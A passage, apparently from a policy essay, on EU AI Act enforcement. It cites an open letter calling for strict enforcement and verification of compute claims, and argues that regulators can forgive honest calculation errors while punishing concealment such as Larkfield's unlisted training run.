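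The Future Society and other groups want a tougher approach. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they ask European leaders to enforce the AI Act fully, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use. They are right that leniency is risky when nobody can check the figures, since any company could then claim it was confused.

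But a regulator can be patient with calculation errors and still enforce firmly against concealment. Uncertainty over synthetic data might excuse Larkfield's low total, but not leaving a second training run out of a register where every run had to be listed, or telling an inspector that training was inference. The regulator should publish its decision after each honest dispute, so that the next company to make the same mistake has less of an excuse.
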